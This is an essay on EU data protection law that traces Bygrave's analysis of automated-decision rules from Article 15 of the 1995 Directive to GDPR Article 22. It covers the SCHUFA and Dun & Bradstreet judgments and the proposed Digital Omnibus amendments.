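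People needed more awareness to use Article 15 than to use most rights. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a customer whose bank refuses her a loan through its website, and who does not see why. She could ask about the logic under Article 12(a), but only if she already suspected that a computer had made the decision. Edwards and Veale observe that access requests take so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders use them effectively.

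Ignorance of the right best explains why so few people brought cases. Those who did were likely to lose because the right was drafted narrowly. A ban like Belgium's should have made ignorance less of a problem, because it did not depend on individuals objecting. Yet FIDIS, which discusses the Belgian ban in detail, reported no case law from Belgium either. A ban still needs a regulator with enough staff to look for violations, and in 2003 the Commission found that such regulators were generally short of resources.

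## What became of his reading under Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR took the place of Article 15 in May 2018. A regulation applies directly, so the same text now binds organisations in Belgium and Italy, whose legislators had turned the Directive into quite different national rules. Article 22(1), which the Court of Justice of the EU reproduces in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Much of this comes from Article 15, but the conditions and safeguards differ:

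| | Article 15 of the Directive | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Processing covered | Automated processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects" | Automated processing, "including profiling" |
| Exceptions | Contract; statute | Contract, if the decision is necessary for it; statute; explicit consent |
| Safeguards under the contract exception | Required only if the organisation does not grant the person's request | Always required: at least human intervention, a chance to express a view and a right to contest the decision |
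| Sensitive data, such as data on health or beliefs | No special rule in the article | Off limits without explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards |

The new safeguards fix a flaw that Bygrave found in the Directive. Under Article 22(3), the loan customer in his example, who was content with a poor offer, can ask for a staff member to look at it. She can also contest the decision itself, not just prompt a review of the criteria behind it. In his later chapter on machine learning, Bygrave considers the right to demand "proper human review" the most valuable achievement of Article 22.

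The exception for consent is harder to defend. The Commission rejected such an exception in 1992 because a job-seeker is in no position to refuse an employer. The GDPR requires consent to be explicit and freely given, and the person keeps the three safeguards, but an applicant who must tick a box to apply still has little bargaining power.

Article 22(3) does not cover decisions that a statute authorises. The legislature must provide "suitable measures" for these decisions, which Bygrave thought might well include a right of review. The Court of Justice went further in 2023, holding that they include at least the three safeguards listed in Article 22(3).

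### Sequels and citations

Much of the 2001 article's visible influence is on Bygrave's own later work. In 2017, he and Isak Mendoza compared Article 22 with its predecessor in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*. They found that Article 22's wording offered stronger protection but doubted that it would significantly affect profiling in practice. Bygrave's *Minding the Machine v2.0* (2019) also examines Article 25, which obliges controllers to build data protection into the design of their systems, and concludes that both articles have significant weaknesses. In 2020, he wrote the chapter on Article 22 in the Oxford University Press commentary on the GDPR, which he edited with Christopher Kuner and Christopher Docksey.

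Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi also cite the original article in their 2017 paper on explanations of automated decisions, although they reach a conclusion that Bygrave rejects. Any influence on the courts is harder to trace. The Court of Justice refers several times to the opinion of its Advocate General, who advises the judges, but cites no academic writers. Where its conclusions match Bygrave's, it may have reached them independently.

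### Whether the decision must involve profiling

Article 15 applied only where the computer evaluated some aspect of a person's character. The phrase "including profiling" in Article 22 leaves it unclear whether such an evaluation is still necessary. Mendoza and Bygrave argued in 2017 that it is, and Giovanni Sartor and Francesca Lagioia took the same view in a 2020 study for the European Parliament. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, supports this view, since it describes a right against decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone.

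By 2020 Bygrave had changed his mind. He now treats profiling and other automated processing as alternative grounds for applying Article 22, and he regards this as the better view of the law as it stands. The wording supports this reading, since "including" normally introduces an example. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot add a condition to it.

In his later view, Article 22 covers decisions that Article 15 did not. It could apply to software that rejects a job application for missing the deadline, or to a cash machine that refuses a withdrawal, if the refusal affects the person seriously enough. Only the condition of significant effects now excludes trivial refusals, which the condition about personal aspects used to exclude as well. Bygrave does not expect this to matter often, because many if not most of the systems that Article 22 covers will involve profiling. The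 GDPR defines profiling broadly, to include any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation, health or movements.

In 2023 the Court of Justice listed three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court did not list the evaluation of personal aspects as a separate condition, which favours Bygrave's later view. But the case concerned credit scoring, which is plainly profiling, and the Court again referred to the evaluation of personal aspects when it explained the purpose of Article 22. It has still not decided whether the article covers an automated decision that involves no such evaluation, such as one based only on a missed deadline.

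### A right or a ban

The Directive let each member state choose between a right to object and a ban, but the GDPR applies the same text in every state, so Article 22 cannot mean both.

The data protection authorities read Article 22 as a ban. In guidelines revised in February 2018, the Article 29 Working Party argued that the word "right" does not mean that people have to invoke it, and that a prohibition protects them whether or not they act. The exceptions support this reading, because it would be strange to exempt decisions to which someone has explicitly consented if the rule only helped those who object. A right to human intervention would also add little for people who could already stop the automated decision by objecting.

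If Article 22 is read as a ban on fully automated decisions, Bygrave writes, it is "a prohibition masquerading as a right". He agrees that this reading gives the provision more force, but not that the legislators enacted it. He relies on a 2021 article by Luca Tosoni and on arguments from the provision's wording, its drafting history and its fit with the rest of the GDPR. A comparison with the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which covers data processing in criminal justice, strengthens the argument from wording. Article 11 of that directive expressly prohibits fully automated decisions, subject to exceptions. The legislators adopted the two laws together, so they could have used similar wording in Article 22 if they had wanted a ban there.

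The Court of Justice sided with the authorities on 7 December 2023. It held that Article 22(1) "lays down a prohibition in principle" and can be breached even if the person affected does not invoke it. The court relied mainly on the list of exceptions, which it read with recital 71 as the only cases in which such decisions are allowed. It did not discuss the drafting history or the contrast with the Law Enforcement Directive. Tosoni and Bygrave's reading arguably fits the text better, but the judgment settles the law. A ban also protects people who do not know that a computer decided about them, and such ignorance was probably the main reason so few people used Article 15.

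### Where the automated decision happens

Bygrave's test in 2000 was whether a person had exercised real influence on the outcome. The data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines use a very similar test. Under them, a decision is still fully automated if someone routinely applies automatic profiles "without any actual influence on the result". The guidelines also require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, which Bygrave had not specified.

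Both tests work best when there is one decision and one possible reviewer. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale (2021) examined processes that mix automated and human stages. Suppose software sorts a thousand job applications and passes fifty to a recruiter, who reads all fifty with care. A human has decided about those fifty people, but nobody has looked at the other 950. One could say that the employer's process as a whole includes adequate human judgement, or that the software made 950 decisions by itself. Binns and Veale identified several such difficulties, including where to locate the decision and whether an early automated step can rule out outcomes before any human is involved. They doubted that courts could find an interpretation that was clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases.

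In the early cases, the courts mostly found that a human was involved and looked no further. Bygrave lists three such rulings, beginning with the German credit-scoring judgment of 2014. On 11 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague considered the "e-screener", a digital questionnaire that the Dutch state used to assess the psychological condition of people applying for gun licences. On 18 December 2020 Austria's Federal Administrative Court considered AMAS, which the public employment service used to estimate job-seekers' prospects of finding work. In each case the court found that the system was not fully automated.

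Austria's data protection authority had forbidden the employment service to use AMAS, but the Federal Administrative Court lifted that order because an adviser had the final say. On 21 December 2023, two weeks after the Court of Justice's judgment on credit scoring, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set the lower court's ruling aside. The lower court had to examine how far the prospects AMAS computed determined what the advisers did.

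The judgment that changed the approach arose from the case of a woman, known in the proceedings as OQ, who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

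The Wiesbaden court had noticed that if only the lender decided, the person would have a right to information that nobody was both able and obliged to give her. The agency would not have to explain the score, because it would have made no decision. The lender could not explain it, because lenders generally do not know how the agency calculates scores.

The Court of Justice closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision. It reasoned from the three conditions:

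1. "Decision" is a broad term and can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and nobody disputed that this was profiling.
3. The score affected OQ significantly, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the Wiesbaden court, a score that is too low leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

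The Court of Justice looked at what lenders generally do with a low score rather than at what any employee had done with OQ's file, which departs from both Bygrave's test and the German judgment of 2014. This makes a claim much easier to prove, since the applicant no longer has to find out how long anyone spent on her case. At least for scores that an agency sells, it also settles a case that Bygrave's test leaves open, in which a loan officer studies every file but always agrees with the computer. The officer exercises judgement, but her bank still draws strongly on the score, so Article 22 can still apply.

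The judgment leaves unclear how often a low score must lead to a refusal before the lender draws "strongly" on it, and refusal in "almost all cases" is an easy example. Another difficulty is that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and mere information when another does, even though the agency calculated it the same way for both. The Court stressed that three parties were involved and that a narrow reading would let them circumvent the rule, so its reasoning is less certain to extend to a company that calculates scores for its own staff to use. The Austrian court's approach to AMAS suggests that it can.

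Scoring of the kind SCHUFA does is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. German law has a provision on scores, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it because it regulates only their use, not their calculation. The Court of Justice left that point to the national judges. It added that any statute authorising such decisions must also comply with the GDPR's general principles.

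### Whether the person is owed an explanation

Bygrave had inferred from the Directive's right to know the "logic involved" that an organisation must be able to explain its software. Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR strengthen that right. They require controllers to disclose that they make automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences. It was unclear whether controllers also had to give the reasons for a particular decision after making it.

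Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR did not give people a right to an explanation of a particular automated decision. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation "of the decision reached" only in recital 71, which is not binding, and Article 22(3) leaves it out of its list of three safeguards. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to inform people when it collects or obtains their data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15, on access, uses the same words as those two articles about logic and "envisaged" consequences, so Wachter and her colleagues thought that it too entitled people only to a general account of how the system works. On their reading, a rejected loan applicant could learn that the bank's software uses income and past debts, but not which of them had counted against her.

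Bygrave replied that several provisions together contain the right to an explanation. His best argument concerns the right to contest a decision, which he regards as a right of review. A review is hardly fair if the person does not know the reasons for the decision, because she cannot tell what to dispute. He also relied on the general duties to process data fairly and transparently and to account for compliance. He conceded that the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers criminal justice, contains no such right.

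The Court of Justice decided the matter on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet was unfavourable. The Court held that GDPR Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system worked and of the result it reached in their case. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, because few people could understand it, but telling the person how far different data about her would have changed the result may be sufficient.

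The Court's reasoning is close to Bygrave's. It linked the explanation to Article 22(3), since people need it to express their views and contest the decision effectively. But it based the right on the access provision, where Wachter and her colleagues had found only a right to a general account of the system. Their point about Article 22(3) still describes its text accurately, and the person still has to request the explanation.

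The Court also ruled on trade secrets, an issue on which SCHUFA had won in Germany in 2014. A controller that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests case by case. National law may not deny access automatically whenever a trade secret is at stake. This fits Bygrave's position that neither interest may cancel out the other. It should also help in practice, because someone outside the company now sees what it is withholding.

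### More cases and a proposal to rewrite the article

People have used Article 22 more than its predecessor. In 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, published a review of how courts and authorities had applied the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, covering more than 70 cases. That figure includes regulators' opinions and guidance as well as disputes, some of which depended on other articles of the GDPR. It is therefore not directly comparable with FIDIS's failure to find any case law on Article 15, but the increase is too large to be explained only by differences in what was counted.

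In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. The new text would drop the reference to a right and instead list the three existing exceptions as the circumstances in which an organisation may make fully automated decisions. It would also relax the exception for contracts, so that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Critics, including AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that this would make automated decisions easier. AK Europa reads the existing law as a general ban.

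The second change matters more than the first. After *OQ v Land Hessen*, an organisation needs an exception to make a decision covered by Article 22, so the width of the exceptions largely determines what the article forbids. A bank can nearly always have an employee decide on a loan, so on a strict reading of "necessary" it could hardly ever use the contract exception for automated refusals. Under the Commission's text it often could. The applicant would still have the right to human intervention and to contest the refusal, but she would have to ask.

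The member states soon rejected the new structure. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed its apparent removal from the first compromise text of the Council of the EU in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the second compromise kept "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". But the easier contract exception survived in recital 38 of that text, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automated processing is not the only way to make it. A recital carries less weight than an article, but courts use recitals to interpret words such as "necessary", as the Court of Justice did with recital 71.

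The European Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June 2026. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely preserves an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has adopted its position, and that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still referred to planned changes to the GDPR on its topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*. As of early December 2026, Article 22 therefore remains in force as adopted in 2016.
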